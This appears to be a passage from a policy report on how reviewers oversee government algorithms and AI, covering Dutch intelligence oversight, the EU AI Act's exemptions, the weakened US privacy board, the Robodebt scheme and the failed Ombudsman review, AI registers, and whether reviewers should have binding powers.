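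It is less clear what the review establishes about AI. The committee made thirteen recommendations, according to *Dutch secret services AIVD en MIVD still haven’t gotten their processes in* (2026) by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom. The group also reads the committee's report as a sign that the services are training their own AI on bulk data, which it says they are not allowed to do. But the committee's main conclusions concern access and data management, so the review is better evidence about the data a model might learn from than about how well any model works.

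The CTIVD came closer to reviewing an algorithm in an earlier inquiry into how the services automatically filter the large amounts of data they intercept. Its summary, *Filteren uit een ongerichte stroom gegevens*, reports that the services used terms inconsistently and lacked some of the checks that help the filter work properly. In some cases they were allowed to keep only metadata, such as who contacted whom and when, and it was unclear whether they complied. The committee planned to investigate next how the services use leads and search terms.

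### What the EU AI Act leaves out

The CTIVD relied on Dutch intelligence law because the AI Act does not apply to systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private company runs them.

The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. If a company sells the same software for searching phone records to an intelligence service and a police force, the Act still applies to the version sold to the police. The intelligence service's use remains exempt, so a market surveillance authority could inspect the software at the police station but not at the service. The exemption is harder to apply when one organisation does both police and national security work. A police unit that monitors extremists might describe its work as national security, and an outsider who doesn't know what the system does would find that hard to dispute.

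The Act covers AI systems used in ordinary policing, migration, asylum and border control, but the public will see less of these systems. Suppliers must normally register a high-risk system in a public EU database. In these fields, most entries go in a secure section that only the European Commission and the responsible national authorities can read. These entries also omit the short description of the system's data and logic that a public entry must include.

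An equality body can't browse the secure section, so it may not know which systems to ask about. It could ask the market surveillance authority for information on any system that helps decide asylum claims, for example, but a broad request is easier to delay or misunderstand than one that names a product. This degree of secrecy isn't always necessary. The Dutch police described their crime-forecasting system in a public register, and the national audit office published criticisms of it while it was still in use.

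Article 78 also requires a police, immigration or asylum authority that develops a high-risk system itself to keep the technical documentation on its premises. On request, the market surveillance authority can immediately consult the documents or obtain a copy. Only staff with the right security clearance may read the documents or any copy.

The right to a copy makes the rule less restrictive, because inspectors don't have to do all their work in the police force's building. The clearance requirement could cause more trouble. If an authority has three people who understand machine learning and only one has clearance, the other two can't help read the documents. Authorities should arrange clearances before they need them, and they have some time to do so, because most of the duties to write such documentation begin in December 2027.

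The Act also bars authorities from including sensitive operational data from police or migration work when they exchange confidential information with one another. Before disclosing other shared information, if doing so would endanger security, they must consult the authority that supplied it and the organisation that uses the system. An inspector might therefore find a fault in one country's police software but be unable to send colleagues abroad the case files that demonstrate it. A description of the fault, with invented cases that reproduce it, would often be enough.

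The US rules on high-impact AI also leave out national security systems, and the Pentagon does not have to publish an inventory of its AI.

### The US oversight board after the removals

In January 2025 President Trump removed the three Democrats on the oversight board, leaving Beth Williams, a Republican, as its only member. The board has five seats and needs three members to do oversight business, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). It had been reviewing a report on facial recognition at airports, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025).

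Two of the dismissed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued in February 2025, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. They argued that the removals were meant to deny the board a quorum. In May, federal judge Reggie Walton ruled in their favour. His opinion, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, describes the board as an independent, nonpartisan group of experts. He wrote that if the president could dismiss members freely, they would be "beholden to the very authority" they oversee, as quoted in The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*.

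The victory had little practical effect. In July 2025 a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit (2025), suspended Walton's order while it considered the government's appeal. In October it put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the firing of a Federal Trade Commission member (Bloomberg Law, *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir*, 2025).

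The Supreme Court sided with the president on 29 June 2026. The next day it declined to hear the case of a dismissed member of another board, which handles federal employees' appeals (Law360, *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*). On 17 November a D.C. Circuit panel considered removals at two little-known boards (Birle, 2026, *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*). The privacy board was probably one of them. Four days earlier, James (2026) had urged the court to protect it in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*.

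LeBlanc and Felten have to show that Congress restricted the president's power to remove them and that the Constitution allows such a restriction. *Slaughter* makes the second point much harder to prove. They can argue that the privacy board only investigates and advises, whereas the Federal Trade Commission makes rules and takes companies to court. A judge might accept that distinction, but the ruling was so broad that LeBlanc and Felten seem more likely to lose.

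#### What one member can do

Without a quorum, the board can't start new investigations or issue its own reports, according to the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank. Its staff can still publish, and on 2 April 2026 they released PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), which lists Williams as the only board member. Section 702 lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, a process that also collects some Americans' communications. The law was due to expire on 20 April unless Congress renewed it.

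The oversight board's staff concluded that the Section 702 programme remained valuable and that recent reforms had improved compliance, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). They published their findings under a policy that applies when the board lacks a quorum. The Cato Institute objected that Congress was being told to rely on the board while the courts were still deciding whether it was lawfully constituted.

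The staff have experience and access to classified records, so they may well be right about compliance. In 2023, when the board had five members, the majority wanted a court to approve the same programme's searches for Americans' communications, and Williams was in the minority. Readers of the 2023 report could compare the two positions. In 2026 no other member could publish a dissent, so it is harder for readers to tell what the staff's conclusions leave out.

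The board's weakness also matters to Europeans. In an interview with Just Security, LeBlanc mentioned their concern about the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, an arrangement for sending personal data to the United States. The framework relied substantially on the board's independent reporting to assure Europeans that their data was adequately protected.

### Secrecy and public trust

Intelligence services have good reasons to hide targets, sources and methods. A spy who learns that a service has a certain phone company's records can switch companies, and a foreign partner may stop sharing data if a public report names it. These are much weaker reasons to hide whether employees had permission to see a dataset, and the CTIVD published its findings on that without a secret annex.

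A review body could publish a model's error rate, for example that it flags about a hundred innocent people for every spy it finds, without revealing anything about a particular target. The service using the model might object that this tells its opponents how likely they are to be caught. A rounded figure, or one that covers several models, would reveal less and still give the public some idea of how many innocent people the service flags.

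A favourable review is especially hard to judge when the reviewer can't show the evidence, because the service may be well run or the reviewer may have missed something. The British ministerial statement of December 2025 described the commissioner's report for 2024 as positive about how authorities had used their powers. That may be deserved, but the prime minister can leave out parts of the commissioner's reports to protect national security. Parliament must be told when this happens.

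Outsiders can still look for indirect evidence, such as who can dismiss the reviewer, whether investigators search the systems themselves, and whether the reviewer has criticised the same service before. Criticism is usually easier to believe than praise, because a review body gains little from inventing faults. The Dutch services, for example, accepted that much of what the CTIVD found needed fixing.

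Reviewers also help readers by stating what they did not examine, because readers could otherwise mistake an omission for approval. The CTIVD listed three subjects it had left out. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2024* explains that it does not cover a historical case involving an MI5 agent because inspectors did no work on it that year.

Binding powers can make a reviewer more credible, because the public can see whether a finding had consequences. In 2020 it came to light that the Dutch intelligence services had kept data on millions of people for too long, and they had to destroy the data after Bits of Freedom complained. The group could win without seeing the data because the complaints body could examine them on its behalf. The Dutch government is revising the intelligence law, and Bits of Freedom says the services want weaker oversight.

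A second cleared reviewer could provide a further check. If a review body has examined 200 uses of a model, a judge or a parliamentary committee with the same clearance could pick 20 at random and examine them again. The public would still have to trust people whose evidence it can't see, but both reviewers would have to miss an error for it to go undetected. The first reviewer could also publish a hash of the evidence file when the review ends. If the service declassified the file decades later, anyone could confirm that nobody had altered it.

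## How reviews are obstructed, and what happens to their findings

A second reviewer can catch the first one's mistakes, but both will miss an error if officials hold back the document that would reveal it. Reviewers can also fail because they ask too narrow a question, have never heard of the system or can lose their jobs for criticising it. Even when they find a fault, the agency may be free to ignore them. Several of these problems arose with Robodebt, an automated scheme that Australia began in 2015 to recover benefit payments.

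### How Robodebt calculated debts

An Australian's benefit depended on what they earned in each fortnight, but the scheme worked from tax records of their pay for the whole year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people connected with the scheme, describes how it dealt with this:

1. The system divided the person's pay for the year by 26 and treated the result as their pay in every fortnight, a method known as income averaging.
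2. It compared this average with the earnings that the person had reported while on benefits.
3. If the average was higher, the department invited the person to prove that they had reported correctly. The fortnights in question could be as far back as 2010.
4. If the person couldn't prove it, the department demanded repayment.

Suppose someone is out of work for 13 fortnights and then earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the other 13. They claim benefits only while out of work and truthfully report no earnings. In this simplified example, the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight, and it falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150.

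| Each fortnight on benefits | Using real earnings | Using averaged earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due | A$500 | A$75 |
| Benefit paid | A$500 | A$500 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$425 |

Over 13 fortnights, the system calculates a debt of A$5,525 for someone who owes nothing. An expert who advised the later public inquiry explains on Austaxpolicy that averaging relied on earnings being stable all year. Stable earnings are unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, and especially for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

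The Australian government recovered more than A$750 million from almost 400,000 people through robodebt between 2016 and 2019, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public*. The calculation was simple enough to check by hand, so difficulty understanding the technology does not explain why the reviews failed.

### The Ombudsman's 2017 investigation

The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigates complaints about Australian federal departments and can recommend changes but not order them. It opened an investigation into Robodebt on 10 January 2017 after many complaints, according to its *Ombudsman gives evidence at Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023). The investigation involved the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, and the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy. Social Services had received internal legal advice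 in 2014 that using averaging to calculate benefits might not be consistent with the law.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission reconstructed what followed from emails and interviews:

| Date in 2017 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 16 January | The Ombudsman's staff met officials from Social Services, who did not mention the 2014 advice |
| 24 January | A Social Services lawyer advised that averaging was lawful as a last resort, but added that she had no details of the data involved |
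| 30 January | The Ombudsman's office sent Human Services an outline of its report |
| 19 February | The office asked Social Services for any legal advice it had received about averaging |
| 23 February | Social Services sent only the 2017 advice, although two of its own lawyers thought the request covered the 2014 advice too |
| 24 February | The office asked for earlier advice that it had seen mentioned in a briefing to ministers |
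| 1 March | Social Services sent both pieces of advice and explained that Human Services had since adjusted the scheme |
| 10 April | The Ombudsman published the report |

A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), later found that the 2017 advice was wrong and that the lawyer had written it under pressure. It also found that the explanation of 1 March was false, because nobody had adjusted the scheme in the way described. Social Services had withheld the instructions its lawyers received in 2014, which would have shown that the earlier advice concerned much the same scheme.

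The Ombudsman's office learned of the 2014 advice only because Human Services gave it a briefing that referred to the advice. Comparing documents from two departments is a good way to find gaps, but in this case the comparison came late, and the office accepted the explanation that came with the missing advice.

Human Services also tried to influence the wording of the report. One official told colleagues they had an opportunity to "effectively co-write the report", because the Ombudsman's staff were short of time and could copy and paste the department's suggestions. Another wanted to "take out problem areas", particularly the sections on accuracy and fairness. Letting an organisation comment on a draft is normal and can prevent factual errors, but it is much riskier when the reviewer lacks the time or expertise to check the comments. The inquiry recommended that the Ombudsman keep a log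 of communications with the department during such investigations. Later readers could then at least see which changes the department had asked for.

The scope of the investigation was another weakness. According to a Human Services official's email, the Ombudsman's staff said at the January meeting that they were comfortable with the policy and would focus on how the department had implemented it. In the final report, the Ombudsman was satisfied that the debts were accurate, "based on the information which is available" to the department at the time. The arithmetic could be accurate and the finding still badly misleading. In the example, the system correctly calculates that someone earning A$1,000 a fortnight has received A$425 too much, but the assumption that the person earned A$1,000 is wrong.

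Richard Glenn, the acting Ombudsman at the time, doubted whether Robodebt was lawful. He told the inquiry that he should have referred the department to a tribunal, according to InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023). A draft of his report raised questions about legality that the final version left out. Some caution was excusable because an ombudsman can't settle a point of law as a court can, but he could have sought outside legal advice. The inquiry found that the published report gave Robodebt a "veneer of legitimacy", according to The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*.

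The Ombudsman's office also had stronger powers than it used. The Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Legislation Committee's *Introduction and key issues* explains that it could issue a formal notice demanding documents, with penalties for refusing. The office instead sent ordinary requests, which carried no penalty, and apparently assumed that public servants would answer in good faith.

### A ruling that applied to one person

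A tribunal identified the flaw before the Ombudsman's report came out. On 8 March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that averaging was not enough to establish that a debt existed or how large it was. The ruling was binding only for the person who had appealed.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that a government lawyer recommended that Human Services accept Carney's decision without appealing, partly because the case supposedly involved no important legal or policy principle. By 19 April, it says, officials were compiling a list of ten cases in which the tribunal had overturned debts from the online system, and one official had warned that leaving such a decision uncontested would "open up Pandora's box". The department could comply with each ruling by cancelling one debt while it sent the same kind of demand to thousands of other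 people.

The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019, two and a half years after the Ombudsman's report. By then the Solicitor-General had advised that aspects of averaging were unlawful. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme records that in 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced every debt based on averaging to zero. The commission recommended that the tribunal's successor publish first-instance benefit decisions with wider significance, which would help outsiders notice when an agency keeps losing on the same point.

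### What happened to the officials

In 2023 the inquiry referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate. An inspector then found that the anti-corruption commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six. An investigation began in April 2025 without the commissioner.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission published its findings in March 2026, nine years after the Ombudsman's investigation. It found that Serena Wilson, a former deputy secretary at Social Services, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. It made a similar finding against Mark Withnell, a Human Services manager, for misleading Social Services while the two departments prepared the scheme for cabinet. It cleared the other four of corrupt conduct, including an official who the inquiry said had also knowingly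 misled the Ombudsman. That official was new to the subject and had relied on colleagues for the explanation she sent. It seems a department can mislead a reviewer even when some of the people writing its replies believe them.

Neither Wilson nor Withnell will be prosecuted as a result. The commission obtained key admissions, but the law does not allow them as evidence in a criminal trial, and the commission thought the remaining evidence too weak.

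### The new duty to assist

Australia changed the Ombudsman's powers on 15 February 2025, when the Parliament of Australia's *Oversight Legislation Amendment (Robodebt Royal Commission Response and Other Measures) Act 2025* (2025) came into force. It carries out two of the inquiry's 57 recommendations:

- Heads of departments must ensure that their staff use their best endeavours to assist the Ombudsman, and each official has the same duty personally.
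- The Ombudsman's staff can search a department's electronic records remotely, after giving written notice of when they will do so.

Someone in charge who doesn't provide reasonable facilities and assistance for a search can be fined up to ten penalty units, which was worth A$3,300 when the law began. They have a defence if remote access would put the records or the system at unacceptable risk. The Act sets no penalty for breaching the general duty to assist, so that duty may matter mainly in disciplinary cases, or when an official wants a reason to resist a superior's order to keep quiet.

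If the Ombudsman's office had been able to search Social Services' files remotely in 2017, an investigator might have found the 2014 advice, and the instructions behind it, by searching for "averaging". The office would still have had to decide to search, and the current Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, doesn't expect to use the power routinely.

The government and the Ombudsman also disagree somewhat about who decides what is relevant. In its explanatory notes, the government expected departments to restrict the Ombudsman to relevant systems and data. Anderson told the Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Legislation Committee that his office must determine relevance, and Robodebt supports his view. In February 2017 a policy official at Social Services argued that the 2014 advice fell outside the Ombudsman's request, and the department at first left the advice out.

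The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme also recommended making business rules and algorithms available for independent experts to examine, and considering giving a body the power to audit automated decisions. The 2025 Act does neither. It helps an Ombudsman who already suspects a problem, but it doesn't help members of the public check a calculation.

### What an AI register can leave out

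Robodebt was well known by 2017, but reviewers often depend on a government's own list of its systems, and such lists can be wrong. In a 2023 government-wide review, GAO found incomplete or inaccurate entries in 15 of 20 US agencies' inventories of AI uses. Two inventories included systems that the agencies later decided were not AI. An auditor working from an inventory can also miss systems that aren't on it, such as the Small Business Administration's fraud pilot.

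Even a complete list of AI systems may contain little information about how they affect people. Canada published its first federal AI register in November 2025. Each entry has fields such as the system's purpose, users, developer, data sources and results. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examined all 409 entries, from 42 departments and agencies, and coded the descriptions by what they revealed about the algorithm, the organisation's procedures and the judgment staff exercise.

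Das and colleagues found that 86% of the systems in the register were for internal use, mostly to improve efficiency. The register described technical capabilities much better than it described staff discretion, the training staff needed or how they dealt with uncertain results. The researchers argue that this presents AI as a reliable tool rather than as part of decisions that people might want to challenge.

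Such a register could accurately describe the benefits agency's fraud model as a supplier-built system that scores claims and is in use by employees. Readers wouldn't learn that officials have four minutes to check each flag, or that someone lowered the threshold from 80 to 70. They might also assume that a system used only by employees has little effect on the public, although this one can stop a claimant's payments.

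Das and colleagues studied the register's wording, not the systems, so staff may be well trained even if an entry doesn't mention training. They also warn that registers may turn accountability into a show of compliance. The warning is fair, but a thin entry is far more useful than none because it gives a reviewer the name of a system to ask about. A few extra fields would help, such as who can reject a system's output, how often they do so, when the agency last tested the system, and where affected people can appeal.

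### Dismissing the reviewer

An agency has less to fear from a reviewer its political leaders can remove. Eight of the US inspectors general President Trump dismissed in January 2025 sued. In September 2025 a federal judge in Washington, Ana Reyes, ruled that he had broken the law by not giving Congress the required notice and reasons. She declined to reinstate them, partly because he could give the notice and dismiss them again.

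The Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling on the heads of independent agencies probably makes stronger protection harder to defend. A duty to give notice might survive, since it doesn't stop the president from removing anyone.

The effect of the dismissals on the reviews themselves is harder to judge. The inspectors general for Defense, Veterans Affairs and the Small Business Administration were among those dismissed, but their offices and most of their staff remained. In September 2026 the inspector general's office at the Small Business Administration published its critical advisory on the agency's AI, so the dismissals did not stop all unwelcome work there.

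To measure the effect, it would be better to compare how many audits each office began before and after January 2025, how many concerned the administration's priorities, and how often agencies resisted requests for records than to count published reports. A count of reports would miss audits that nobody dared to start, and an office could publish as many as before while choosing safer subjects. Changes in budgets and staffing could still explain part of any difference between the two periods.

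Shortages of technical staff can weaken a review without anyone intending it. US law requires the Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal job categories, to create or update a category for AI work. According to GAO, it still had not done so in May 2024, though it had estimated how many AI-related posts the government had and forecast future numbers. Without a standard category, an inspector general's office may find it harder to advertise for someone who can test a model. It also has to compete with agencies and companies for the same people.

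### Who has to act on a finding

After a review, the deadline for a reply and the power to stop the system often belong to different people:

| Reviewer | Who must respond, and when | Who can stop the system |
|---|---|---|
| GAO | The agency head, in writing to Congress, within 180 days | The agency, or Congress by law |
| US inspector general | Managers decide on audit recommendations within six months and should finish the work within twelve | The agency head |
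| Commonwealth Ombudsman (Australia) | The department, if the Ombudsman asks what it has done; the law sets no fixed number of days | The department or its minister |
| Netherlands Court of Audit | The minister, usually in a reply published with the audit | The minister |
| Data protection authority (EU) | The organisation, by the date in the authority's order | The authority |
| Market surveillance authority (EU) | The company or agency responsible, normally within 15 working days of an order to correct a fault | The authority |
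| Court | The government, by the date in the judgment | The court |

The first four can publish an alarming report, but the agency can keep using the system. After the 2022 audit of Dutch government algorithms, for example, the organisations concerned kept all six algorithms that had failed in use while they worked on repairs.

In its 2023 review, GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. Ten of those agencies agreed with what GAO asked of them, and only one rejected its recommendation outright. By the summer of 2024, more than seven months later, the results were as follows:

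| What GAO asked for | Recommendations | Implemented | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the agency's AI inventory | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Everything else, such as guidance, staffing and compliance plans | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| Total | 35 | 4 | 31 |

Agencies had implemented 11% of GAO's recommendations. The rate is probably higher today, because the figures cover a short period and many agencies had set themselves deadlines in late 2024 or early 2025. But correcting an inventory is one of the easier things an auditor can ask for, and none of the 15 agencies asked to do so had satisfied GAO. Homeland Security sent a new inventory that still had gaps. The Environmental Protection Agency reported that it had updated its own, but GAO didn't count this as implemented because the agency hadn't provided a copy.

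The label "implemented" can also overstate what a recommendation achieved. GAO had asked the Office of Management and Budget for a public roadmap of its AI policy, and the office disagreed. GAO still closed the recommendation as implemented, because an executive order by President Biden already contained a list of actions and deadlines. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Auditors rarely reopen a recommendation when the solution disappears, but a reader of the figures would reasonably assume that the solution was still in place.

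In December 2023 GAO also made three recommendations about the Pentagon's AI workforce. By September 2025 the department had partly carried out one, on making its staffing plans consistent, and the other two were open. The department planned to label its AI jobs in its personnel systems by September 2026 and to finish assigning responsibility for the work by March 2027, more than three years after GAO's report. It also said it needed more money, which auditors can't provide.

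### Advice or orders

Binding powers would shorten some of these delays. A data protection authority that finds a fraud model unlawful can forbid the agency to process claimants' data with it, and the agency must stop or appeal. But the authority can be wrong, and shutting down a benefits system by mistake could leave thousands of people without money. Orders therefore need stronger evidence and a fair chance for the agency to reply, which takes time. Governments also sometimes disobey orders, as Spain's energy ministry did when it failed to hand over the BOSCO code promptly.

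People who prefer advisory reviewers argue that officials are more candid with them, so these reviewers hear about more faults. An engineer who suspects a fault might mention it to an auditor who can only criticize the agency in a report. If the auditor could fine the agency or close the project, the agency's lawyers would want to approve every answer, and the engineer might not mention the fault at all.

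The Dutch intelligence services reported most of their unlawful access to data themselves, to a committee that mainly makes recommendations. However, they knew that the committee's investigators could search their systems.

Robodebt is strong evidence against relying on officials' candour. They misled the Ombudsman even though he could only recommend changes. A public finding that the scheme was unlawful would have been extremely damaging even without an order to stop it. How open officials are probably depends more on how much a finding would harm them than on whether the reviewer's powers are binding. Advisory review may therefore work well for a poorly organised governance board but badly for a scheme that ministers have promised will save a billion dollars.

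Lawmakers can also encourage candour by limiting how testimony can be used against witnesses. The National Anti-Corruption Commission could compel witnesses to give evidence, and it obtained admissions that prosecutors can't use against them. This revealed more of the truth but could make convictions harder to obtain. In Britain, government bodies have a duty of candour, which requires them to disclose the relevant facts when someone challenges their decisions in court. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards propose making audits of algorithms part of this duty, so that judges, who can give binding orders, don't have to rely on a department's own account of its software.

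Another option is to divide the work between an auditor and a regulator. Suppose the auditor finds that the benefits agency's model flags honest people born abroad three times as often as others. The auditor could give the agency 90 days to fix the problem or justify it in public. If the agency did neither, the case would go automatically to the regulator, which could suspend the model. Engineers could still talk to the auditor fairly freely, and the agency couldn't just wait for everyone to lose interest. During those 90 days, the agency should keep paying flagged claimants until an official has checked their files.
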